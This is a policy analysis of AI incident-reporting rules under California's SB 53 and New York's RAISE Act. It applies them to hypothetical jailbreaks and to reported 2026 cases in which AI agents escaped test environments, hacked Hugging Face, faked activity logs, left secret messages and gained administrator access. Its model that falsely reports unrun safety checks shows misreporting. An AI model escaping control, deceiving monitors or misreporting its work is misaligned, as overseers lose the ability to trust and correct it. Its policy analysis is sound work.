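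A developer that challenged such a rule would have reasonable arguments. Legislators considered a broader definition in June and replaced it, so a court might doubt that they meant to let the office restore it. None of the three examples concerns a new kind of incident. The phrase "may consider" is also an odd way to grant a power, since an agency does not normally need permission to consider something. The office would have its strongest legal case with follow-up reports, and it could recommend the broader change to legislators in its annual report.

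Even so, New York is closer than California to the working group's suggestion that lawmakers consider letting agencies widen the reporting criteria, because New York's office arguably has that power.

Rather than rely on the office to act, Gounardes introduced a bill with Assemblymember Jordan Wright at the end of October 2026, known as RAISE Act 2.0 (S10731). According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would require developers to report significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours, which would restore part of what the sponsors lost in the negotiations. Developers would also have to report significant increases in a model's ability to automate research. The bill would apply to frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years, including those that haven't yet released a product.

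It would also let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop dangerous activities, including deploying a model in New York.

### Preparations and federal preemption

In September 2026, Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire and said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state planned to begin directing large developers to register in November (*New York plans November registration push for large AI developers*, 2026). By 17 November, registration was open and Attorney General Letitia James had announced an AI unit to enforce the act, EconoTimes reported.

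In early December, the office had a registration system but no incident rules in force. Its rulemaking power begins with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027, so at first developers will have to interpret "determination" and "reasonable belief" from the text of the statute, without regulations.

Like Cal OES, New York's office can designate a federal reporting standard that developers may follow instead of the state's, if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A federal rule with a ten-day deadline might qualify in California but would be hard to call equivalent to New York's 72-hour deadline. Unlike California, New York requires developers that use a federal standard to send the office copies of their federal reports when they file them.

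Federal preemption could override both laws. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 does not do so by itself, and any challenge would require further agency action or a court case. Congress could override the laws directly. Because the two incident rules are so similar, a federal law that displaced one would probably displace the other, and if it imposed no reporting duty of its own, developers could stop reporting to either state. A narrower law might override only some provisions. New York's act provides that the rest should survive if a court strikes down one part, and SB 53 gives way only to the extent that federal law preempts it. In November 2026, an advocate of RAISE Act 2.0 was still citing the lack of a federal AI policy as a reason for states to act, according to StateScoop.

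## Must a jailbreak be reported if nobody has been harmed?

A jailbreak that has harmed nobody usually doesn't have to be reported. Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act requires a developer to report a jailbreak just because it works, however dangerous the model's answers are. The June 2025 RAISE bill would probably have required developers to report the most dangerous jailbreaks.

### Five cases

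The first three cases involve the same jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses the safeguards four companies put on their models to prevent their use in cyberattacks. Every developer in the examples is large enough to fall under all three texts. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act share a column because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a critical safety incident the same way SB 53 does. For these cases, the two laws differ mainly in how soon a report is due.

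| Case | SB 53 and final RAISE Act | June 2025 RAISE bill | Wording in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An outside tester finds the jailbreak, and nobody has misused it | No, with a possible exception if the model hides its answers | Probably, if it unlocks help that could cause critical harm | "Deceptive techniques", "critical failure" |
| 2. Criminals use it to cause $200 million in damage and no injuries | Probably not | Very likely | "Materialization", and "loss of control" if anyone is hurt |
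| 3. Criminals use it to cause over $1 billion in damage | Yes, if the model attacked without meaningful human oversight and contributed materially | Very likely | "Meaningful human oversight", "materially contribute" |
| 4. Someone steals a model's weights, with no known victim | No | Very likely, if the model is dangerous | "Demonstrable evidence" |
| 5. A model misleads its developer during ordinary work | Only if this subverts controls or monitoring and shows a material increase in catastrophic risk | Only if it gives demonstrable evidence of increased risk | "Materially increased catastrophic risk" |

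### A jailbreak that nobody has misused

In the first case, nobody has accessed the weights, nobody is hurt and no catastrophe has occurred, so the only category that could apply is deception, which doesn't require harm. That category covers a model deceiving its developer, whereas a jailbreak normally involves someone tricking the model.

But a jailbreak might also instruct the model to disguise its answers from the developer's monitoring. The definition in AGORA's copy of SB 53 covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring, and doesn't require the model to do so on its own initiative. The tester's experiment would probably still fall outside the definition, which excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behavior and doesn't say the developer must run them. A criminal's use of the same prompt would not be an evaluation, so the developer might have to report it before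 any damage occurred if it also showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the June bill, the tester's discovery could have counted as a "critical failure" of a technical control, or as unauthorized use of the model if the developer's terms forbade such requests. Either would also have had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Working software for attacking a power grid would have been good evidence. A developer might have objected that the weakness had existed since release, so discovering it did not increase the risk. That argument seems weak, because a weakness becomes more dangerous once there is a prompt that others can copy.

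Even under the June bill, the other three companies might not have known about the jailbreak if the tester had written to only one. The New York State Senate's print of the bill doesn't require officials to warn the others.

### The same jailbreak in two attacks

In the second case, criminals use the jailbreak to destroy a hotel chain's data, causing $200 million in damage. The loss-of-control category requires an injury or death, and catastrophic risk starts above $1 billion, so the developer probably doesn't have to report the incident.

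The main uncertainty is when a catastrophic risk "materializes". A cautious developer might report the attack if the malicious software could easily have spread to hundreds of companies and stopped only because an engineer happened to notice it.

If the same attack turns off the lights in a hotel stairwell and a guest falls and breaks a wrist, the developer has to decide whether a jailbreak is a "loss of control", a phrase that neither law defines. The developer has lost control over what its model will write, but the criminals are directing the model. If the phrase means that nobody can direct the model, the attack still isn't reportable. If losing the developer's safeguards is enough, the injury makes the attack reportable, even though $200 million in damage alone did not.

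The June bill would very likely have required a report with or without the injury, since the attack showed what could happen when the safeguard failed. The bill counted harm inflicted by other people only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the attacker's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm. A developer might have disputed whether these conditions were met before the first attack, but afterward it could hardly have called a second attack with the same prompt unforeseeable.

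In the third case the damage is $1.2 billion, but SB 53 and the final RAISE Act also require the harm to come from a listed kind of conduct. The relevant kind here is a cyberattack by a model with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The attack meets this condition if the criminals chose a target and left the model to do the rest, but not if they directed each step.

Real attacks may fall between these two. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told a California hearing in August 2026 about a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's model to spy on 30 organizations. According to CalMatters' transcript, the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. That percentage doesn't settle the legal question, because a person who spends ten minutes a day approving targets may do very little of the work and still supervise it meaningfully.

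Another listed kind of conduct is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This is better read as not covering every jailbreak, because the user gets around the safeguards and the model follows the user's instructions. A jailbroken model does what its developer has forbidden, but if that always counted as evasion, a jailbroken model's cyberattack would qualify even with a person directing each step, and the oversight condition would rarely exclude such attacks.

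The developer's activities must also "materially contribute" to the damage, and the laws don't define how large a contribution has to be. Guru said that attackers now split their work into small steps, give the simpler ones to less capable open-weight models, and return to frontier models to finish. A jailbreak that works on four companies' models makes it easy to divide an attack among them. One model might find the weakness, another write the software and a third plan the theft of passwords. Each developer could see only its own model's part, and might reasonably doubt that it mattered much.

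The developer may not know that its model was involved in an attack. At the same hearing, a witness from the security company Palo Alto Networks expected it to be very difficult to identify which attacks people had launched through a frontier model.

It is also unclear how to count the damage. If an attack destroys $700 million of data and causes $500 million in lost bookings, a developer could argue that only the data counts, because both laws refer to "damage to, or loss of, property". The attack would then be too small to report. The June bill referred to "damages to rights in money or property", which fits lost income better.

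New York's final act makes reporting a little safer for large developers by preserving their right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. SB 53 has no such provision, but it doesn't treat a report as an admission of fault either.

### Stolen weights with no known victim

The fourth case, stolen weights, is clearer. Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act requires a developer to report the theft until someone is hurt or the damage is catastrophic. Catastrophic damage caused by a thief can count because the definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "storage" of a model as well as its use.

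A developer may not know that someone has been harmed. Under SB 53, an injury the developer never discovers doesn't start the reporting period. New York's reasonable-belief test could require a report sooner, for example if police found a copy of the model on the computer of someone who had just attacked a water plant and made several people ill.

An employee may have legal protection for reporting a danger that the company doesn't have to report. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't require companies to tell Cal OES about a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. If the stolen model could give expert help with a biological weapon, a safety engineer could probably report the company's poor security to the Attorney General and be protected from retaliation, while the company could lawfully say nothing to Cal OES about the theft.

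Under the June bill, the developer's own tests might have provided the demonstrable evidence of increased risk by showing what a malicious user could do with the model.

### A model that misleads its developer

In the fifth case, engineers ask a model to run 500 safety checks on its planned successor. It runs 300 and reports that all 500 passed.

The developer first has to rule out an honest mistake, since models often make false statements without any apparent strategy. Deception would be easier to establish if records showed that the model had fabricated results for the other 200 checks. The false report must also have subverted the developer's controls or monitoring, which it probably did if the developer relied on these checks to decide whether to release the new model.

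The last condition is a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer should probably report if the missing checks tested whether the successor would help someone make a biological weapon, but probably needn't if they tested whether it answered in the right language. In cases between these, much depends on what the risk is compared with. A developer that already knew its models sometimes fabricated test results might say that another example added nothing to the risk. A regulator could answer that the risk was higher than the developer had previously admitted. The text doesn't clearly support either answer.

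The exclusion for tests covers only those designed to elicit deception, so it doesn't apply to this case. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of safety evaluation from which OpenAI's models escaped in 2026. That description is too broad, because the evaluation tested hacking ability. The June bill had no exclusion for tests, so a developer might have had to report behavior its own researchers had deliberately provoked.

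### The case for reporting only harm

Apart from some cases of deception, the two laws require reports only after harm has happened. A flaw-reporting system would collect reports of weaknesses while developers still had time to fix them.

The main argument for the narrower approach is that a broader one could produce too many reports. Guru said that about 50 organizations using Anthropic's Mythos model to check software had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in a month. An official who spent an hour on each would need about five years to review them all. These were ordinary software flaws, and dangerous jailbreaks are presumably rarer, but AI can help people search for jailbreaks too. The four companies in the first case might also each report the same prompt.

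Reports of harm are also easier to judge, because officials can usually confirm that someone broke a wrist but would need technical staff to tell whether a jailbreak gave a criminal any real help. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to require AI companies to report every security incident. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also praises the law's clear and narrow scope, though it mainly discusses which models and companies the law covers.

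Another concern is that hackers could exploit flaws in the state's systems to steal the working jailbreaks it collects. Guru mentioned that California's security operations center had quickly found 40 vulnerabilities using Anthropic's ordinary public models. The state could reduce this risk by asking for a general description and leaving the exact prompt with the developer, but the report would then be harder to check.

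Cal OES also can't repair a model. Guru told legislators that the hard part was now fixing vulnerabilities quickly enough, rather than finding them. If the same engineers have to write reports and repair safeguards, a duty to report every jailbreak could slow down the repairs. This is a good argument against reporting every flaw to the state, but it doesn't justify withholding flaws from other companies that could fix their own models.

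### What the states will miss

Waiting for harm before reporting a jailbreak leaves very little time to prevent more harm. Guru cited figures from the security company Mandiant showing that attackers took an average of about two months to start exploiting a newly discovered vulnerability in 2018, and about five days by 2023. She said attacks now commonly begin before a fix exists. These figures concern conventional software, which Anthropic sells tools to defend, but a jailbreak is often easier to use because the attacker may only have to copy some text. California's 15-day deadline starts after the harm, so the state could receive its first report long after other criminals had begun using the same prompt.

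An early warning can help even when a repair takes time. The Palo Alto Networks witness described "virtual patching", in which a firewall blocks attempts to exploit an unfixed flaw. AI developers could similarly block requests that resemble a known jailbreak while they work on a better safeguard, but only if someone has told them about it.

A 1974 plane crash shows the danger of not sharing such warnings. That December, a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines. NASA's confidential reporting system for near misses began in 1976. A developer that learns of a jailbreak affecting its competitors is in much the same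 position as United, which would not have had to report its near miss under a rule that covered only crashes.

AI companies recently learned a similar lesson, with less serious results. OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, though SB 53 didn't require it to report the attack. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test logs, where it found three cases it hadn't noticed. In each, its models had entered real organizations' systems from test environments that someone had connected to the internet by mistake.

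Because such disclosures are voluntary, nobody knows how many near misses there have been. KQED noted that silence from other developers doesn't show that their models have never escaped. This is a serious gap in SB 53, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that governments needn't choose between acting too early and too late. The law will do little to help governments avoid that choice if most of the evidence arrives only after a disaster.

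A flaw-reporting rule would miss some dangers too, especially if it covered only severe flaws. The Palo Alto Networks witness said that frontier models can combine several minor software weaknesses into a serious attack. Minor weaknesses in a model's safeguards might combine in the same way. One prompt might reveal which requests the developer's monitor doesn't flag, and another might produce harmful answers in a form that the monitor always catches. Neither would look urgent alone, but together they could be dangerous. To find such combinations, someone would have to see the minor reports, which is difficult in a system designed to keep the number of reports low.

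### Separate channels for harms and flaws

Aviation and computer security handle this conflict partly by separating different kinds of reports. In the United States, aircraft accident reports go to the National Transportation Safety Board, while pilots can report near misses to NASA in confidence. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA has a similar division. Bommasani and colleagues note that it administers incident reporting and runs a separate platform where researchers can report vulnerabilities to participating government agencies.

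These examples support a second channel for reporting flaws, with its own staff and a less demanding form, that passes warnings to the companies able to act on them. They don't justify making AI developers report every jailbreak under the same rules as a catastrophe. With a separate channel, most of the objections to collecting flaws would be much weaker, because minor jailbreaks wouldn't obscure reports of deaths and officials wouldn't have to decide whether each jailbreak was a critical safety incident. The channel would still need strong security and funding for staff to sort the reports.

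## How has California's reporting channel worked since January 2026?

Very little is public about what developers have told California under SB 53, because Cal OES receives the reports in confidence and its first annual summary isn't due until 2027. The law's biggest test so far came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organizations' computer systems. Cal OES said that SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report the most serious of these incidents. The state's Government Operations Agency has since proposed a wider reporting rule.

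### What the public can see

The page for the reporting portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center does not list how many reports Cal OES has received. In Counsel Stack's copy of the law, the exemption from public records requests covers the reports themselves, so Cal OES could probably publish the total number.

Even some legislators seem to know little about compliance with SB 53. On 10 August 2026, two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had handled the bill the year before, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law, according to CalMatters' transcript. She added that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. If she meant the threshold of 10^26 training operations, the law may have initially applied to no company. Mission Local took her to mean the thresholds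 for reporting an incident.

The confidential summaries of internal risk may prove the more useful part of the channel, because developers must send them even if no one has been hurt. A large developer on the default three-month schedule would have sent about three by December 2026, if it had assessments to summarize. The public doesn't know whether any summaries included a warning about the kind of failure that happened in July.

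On the day of the hearing, Governor Newsom announced an AI cyber defense program within the same center. The program is meant to help the state find weaknesses in its own systems, but it might also give the center more people who can understand developers' technical reports.

### What the agents did

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the California State Assembly's background paper for the August hearing, quotes a press account of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face's servers.

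KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source on 21 July. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the hearing that the company had found no evidence that the agents had taken OpenAI customers' data or had broad access to Hugging Face customers' data.

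On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed the three cases it had found in its own test logs. Kyla Guru of Anthropic stressed at the hearing that these models had not broken out, since an outside evaluator had left the internet connection open. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no connection. Anthropic said the incident affected no customer data.

More incidents became public in the autumn. Some of the entries below come from the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four advocacy groups filed against five AI companies in November. The complaint is one side's account, though it cites news reports for each incident.

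| Developer | Outcome | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced a breach, and OpenAI then identified its models as the source |
| Anthropic | Models entered the systems of three organizations | Anthropic searched its test logs and published the results |
| OpenAI | Agents hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it |
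| OpenAI | An agent gained access to an Australian government health database | Journalists reported it in September |
| Anthropic | A model sent Philadelphia police a false report | Journalists reported it in October |
| Anthropic | A model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department | Anthropic disclosed it in October |

The visa case shows how mild some of these events were. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill out a practice form but submitted the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. But the model did this across May and August, and Anthropic didn't tell the public until October.

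Nobody knows the total number of incidents. The advocacy groups, summarizing press reports, say that companies were investigating thousands of similar events. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI provides a more solid figure. In it, California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

### Did SB 53 require the companies to report?

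Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the August hearing that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local found that SB 53 also didn't cover the Anthropic incidents or similar ones at Meta.

For most of the incidents in the table, this seems right. Loss of control counts only if someone dies or suffers a bodily injury, and no account of these events mentions a death or injury. No account puts the damage near $1 billion. Guru told the hearing that one of the models in Anthropic's three cases wasn't a frontier model. Anthropic would not have had to report that model's actions even if someone had been hurt, because SB 53 only encourages reports about less powerful models. Guru suggested reconsidering whether the law's threshold was too high.

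The attack on Hugging Face is a closer case because the law's category for models that deceive their developers doesn't require any harm. Descriptions of SB 53 that summer often left this category out. The California State Assembly summarized the reporting duty as covering death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and KQED described it similarly. A single injury is enough to make a loss of control reportable, but Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that it would have to threaten 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

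At least about two weeks after Snow testified, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the attack. They found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local.

If OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor its agents, faking them looks very much like using deceptive techniques to subvert monitoring. The exclusion for tests of deception probably doesn't apply to a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's best argument would be that the behavior did not show "materially increased catastrophic risk", because the attack did limited damage. But this part of the definition concerns risk rather than damage done, and agents that can attack another company unsupervised and falsify the record of what they did would seem to make a much worse attack more likely.

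The models would also need to have passed the training threshold. If they did, there is a good case that SB 53 required a report, though Cal OES evidently thought otherwise. The case would have been easier to make under the July 2025 draft, which had no such test of risk.

It's also hard to say when the report would have been due, since the 15-day deadline runs from discovery. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. But it limited the outside investigators to an 18-day period, from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well it had responded to what it knew. Their findings were useful for understanding the agents' behavior, but couldn't establish what OpenAI knew and when.

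A company can report an incident that the law doesn't cover. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson said, without naming Cal OES, that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. OpenAI also notified European Union authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research organization. Anthropic itself reported the visa applications to the government. Whether either company also filed anything with California is confidential.

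### Investigations and lawsuits

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has been more visible than Cal OES. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute, which did not involve incident reports, seems to have been about whether OpenAI had followed its own safety framework. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The group answered that if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. Bonta's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

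California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September. In his announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he said his office was also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with California law.

The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in mid-November. His *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

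Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. His complaint alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If that's true, Cal OES may also struggle to get information from companies, because it can't issue subpoenas under SB 53's reporting section.

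The state therefore got the figure of 80 losses of control from an investigation that began after a public scandal. Some of those events may have been trivial, but officials could not have relied on SB 53's incident reports to learn how often OpenAI's agents escaped its control.

Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If those policies were part of OpenAI's published framework, the state could seek a penalty under SB 53 for the failure to follow them, even where it couldn't penalize OpenAI for not reporting the result.

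### Calls to widen the rule

On 22 August, OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It suggested covering models still in training or evaluation. That change alone would not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable as a loss of control, because the attack would still not have met the injury condition.

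Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Newsom's spokesperson replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". However, only the Legislature can update the incident rule.

Newsom began that process on 18 September with Executive Order N-9-26, which also raised questions about audits and a kill switch. The order directed the Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and advise on updating the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and cover the incidents that large developers had recently reported. The order sought advice on whether such a change was feasible and likely to work, and did not itself change anyone's duties.

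The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's summary, it proposes that California expand safety incident reporting. The same recommendation would require developers to have independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The shutdown power made headlines, including LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

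That power would depend heavily on the reporting rule, because officials could hardly order an emergency shutdown if nobody had to tell them about the emergency. The agents' hacking in July lasted about five days, so a developer that used its full 15 days could have reported it after it ended. The 24-hour rule wouldn't help with an event that doesn't qualify as an incident.

None of these recommendations is law. The Legislature would have to pass a bill, and because Newsom's term ends in January 2027, his successor would probably decide whether to sign it.

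### What a wider definition would have to cover

Newsom's order calls for a definition of "loss of control" that covers the recent incidents, but those incidents have less in common than the phrase suggests. The table applies three illustrative triggers, which don't come from the state's report, to four of the incidents.

| Incident | Model leaves its test environment | Model gains unauthorized access to an outside system | Model takes a real-world action that nobody authorized |
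|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's models enter three organizations' systems | Doubtful, since the connection was already open | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's model submits visa applications | Doubtful | Probably not, since the State Department's site accepts applications | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents compromise the company's own infrastructure | Probably | No | Yes |

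In the last case, Bonta says in his complaint that swarms of experimental agents obtained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. This may be the most alarming of the four cases, because a model with such access might be able to interfere with the safeguards meant to contain it. A rule that covered only incidents with outside victims would miss it.

The broadest trigger covers all four, but it would also cover a coding assistant that deleted the wrong file. Legislators could narrow it by adding a test of seriousness, such as access to another organization's systems, access to the developer's own security controls, or repeated behavior that the developer failed to notice. Any of these would be easier to apply than "materially increased catastrophic risk", since engineers could usually check for them in the logs.

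GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Its brief, published the same day as Newsom's order, also recommends requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious events and specifying which data developers must preserve. Both proposals respond to weaknesses in the Hugging Face investigation, in which OpenAI chose whom to admit and what they could examine. Developers would also have to plan how to fix what went wrong, and regulators would check that they had fixed it and share the lessons with other companies.

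GovAI also suggests testing safe harbors for companies that report early and candidly. In 2026, OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic find three incidents it had missed, and within four months the state had sued OpenAI over the attack. Bonta may well have been right to sue, particularly if the company withheld evidence. But another developer might conclude that it's safer not to disclose a similar event when the law doesn't require a report. A clear duty to report would make silence less tempting, and limited protection for prompt reports would help further without excusing the conduct that caused the incident.

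### Federal reporting

Some members of Congress would rather leave the subject to the federal government. Ro Khanna told Mission Local that he didn't regret opposing SB 1047 and that federal regulation was the better way.

The federal government has started to act on AI incidents, though not yet by statute. After Anthropic's disclosures in October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

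If that process produces a written standard, Cal OES could consider designating it as a substitute for California's rule. California's rule is so narrow that a federal standard covering near misses could easily be stricter.

### Carnegie's advice

In *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues call the law "a critical first step" and expect incidents to become more frequent and consequential. They ask for enough information on serious incidents, and they expect early choices about how to sort that information to shape the state's approach for years.

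The Carnegie report shares many contributors with the 2025 report that inspired the law. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both, Ian Klaus and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar contributed to both, and Dawn Song advised on both. The Carnegie report is therefore best read as the group's view of how its ideas should work in practice, and its approval of the basic approach isn't independent evidence that the approach is sound. Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a direct interest. Michael Chen went to Cal OES, Cuéllar to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, to OpenAI.

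The Carnegie report and the state's November recommendations differ on how far to trust developers. The Carnegie report, by Ziosi and colleagues, would let companies design their own risk management and have government check it, while the state's report would impose baseline standards. Both approaches need good incident reports, the first to check companies' claims and the second to learn whether the standards are working.

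Sorting the reports would matter much more under a wider rule. If five companies each reported 80 losses of control a year, Cal OES would receive about eight reports a week, which a small technical staff could probably handle. If the advocacy groups are right that the true number runs into the thousands, the office would need a way to pick out the serious cases quickly. One way to start would be to require a short initial notice for every event and a full report only for those that affected outsiders or the developer's own safeguards.
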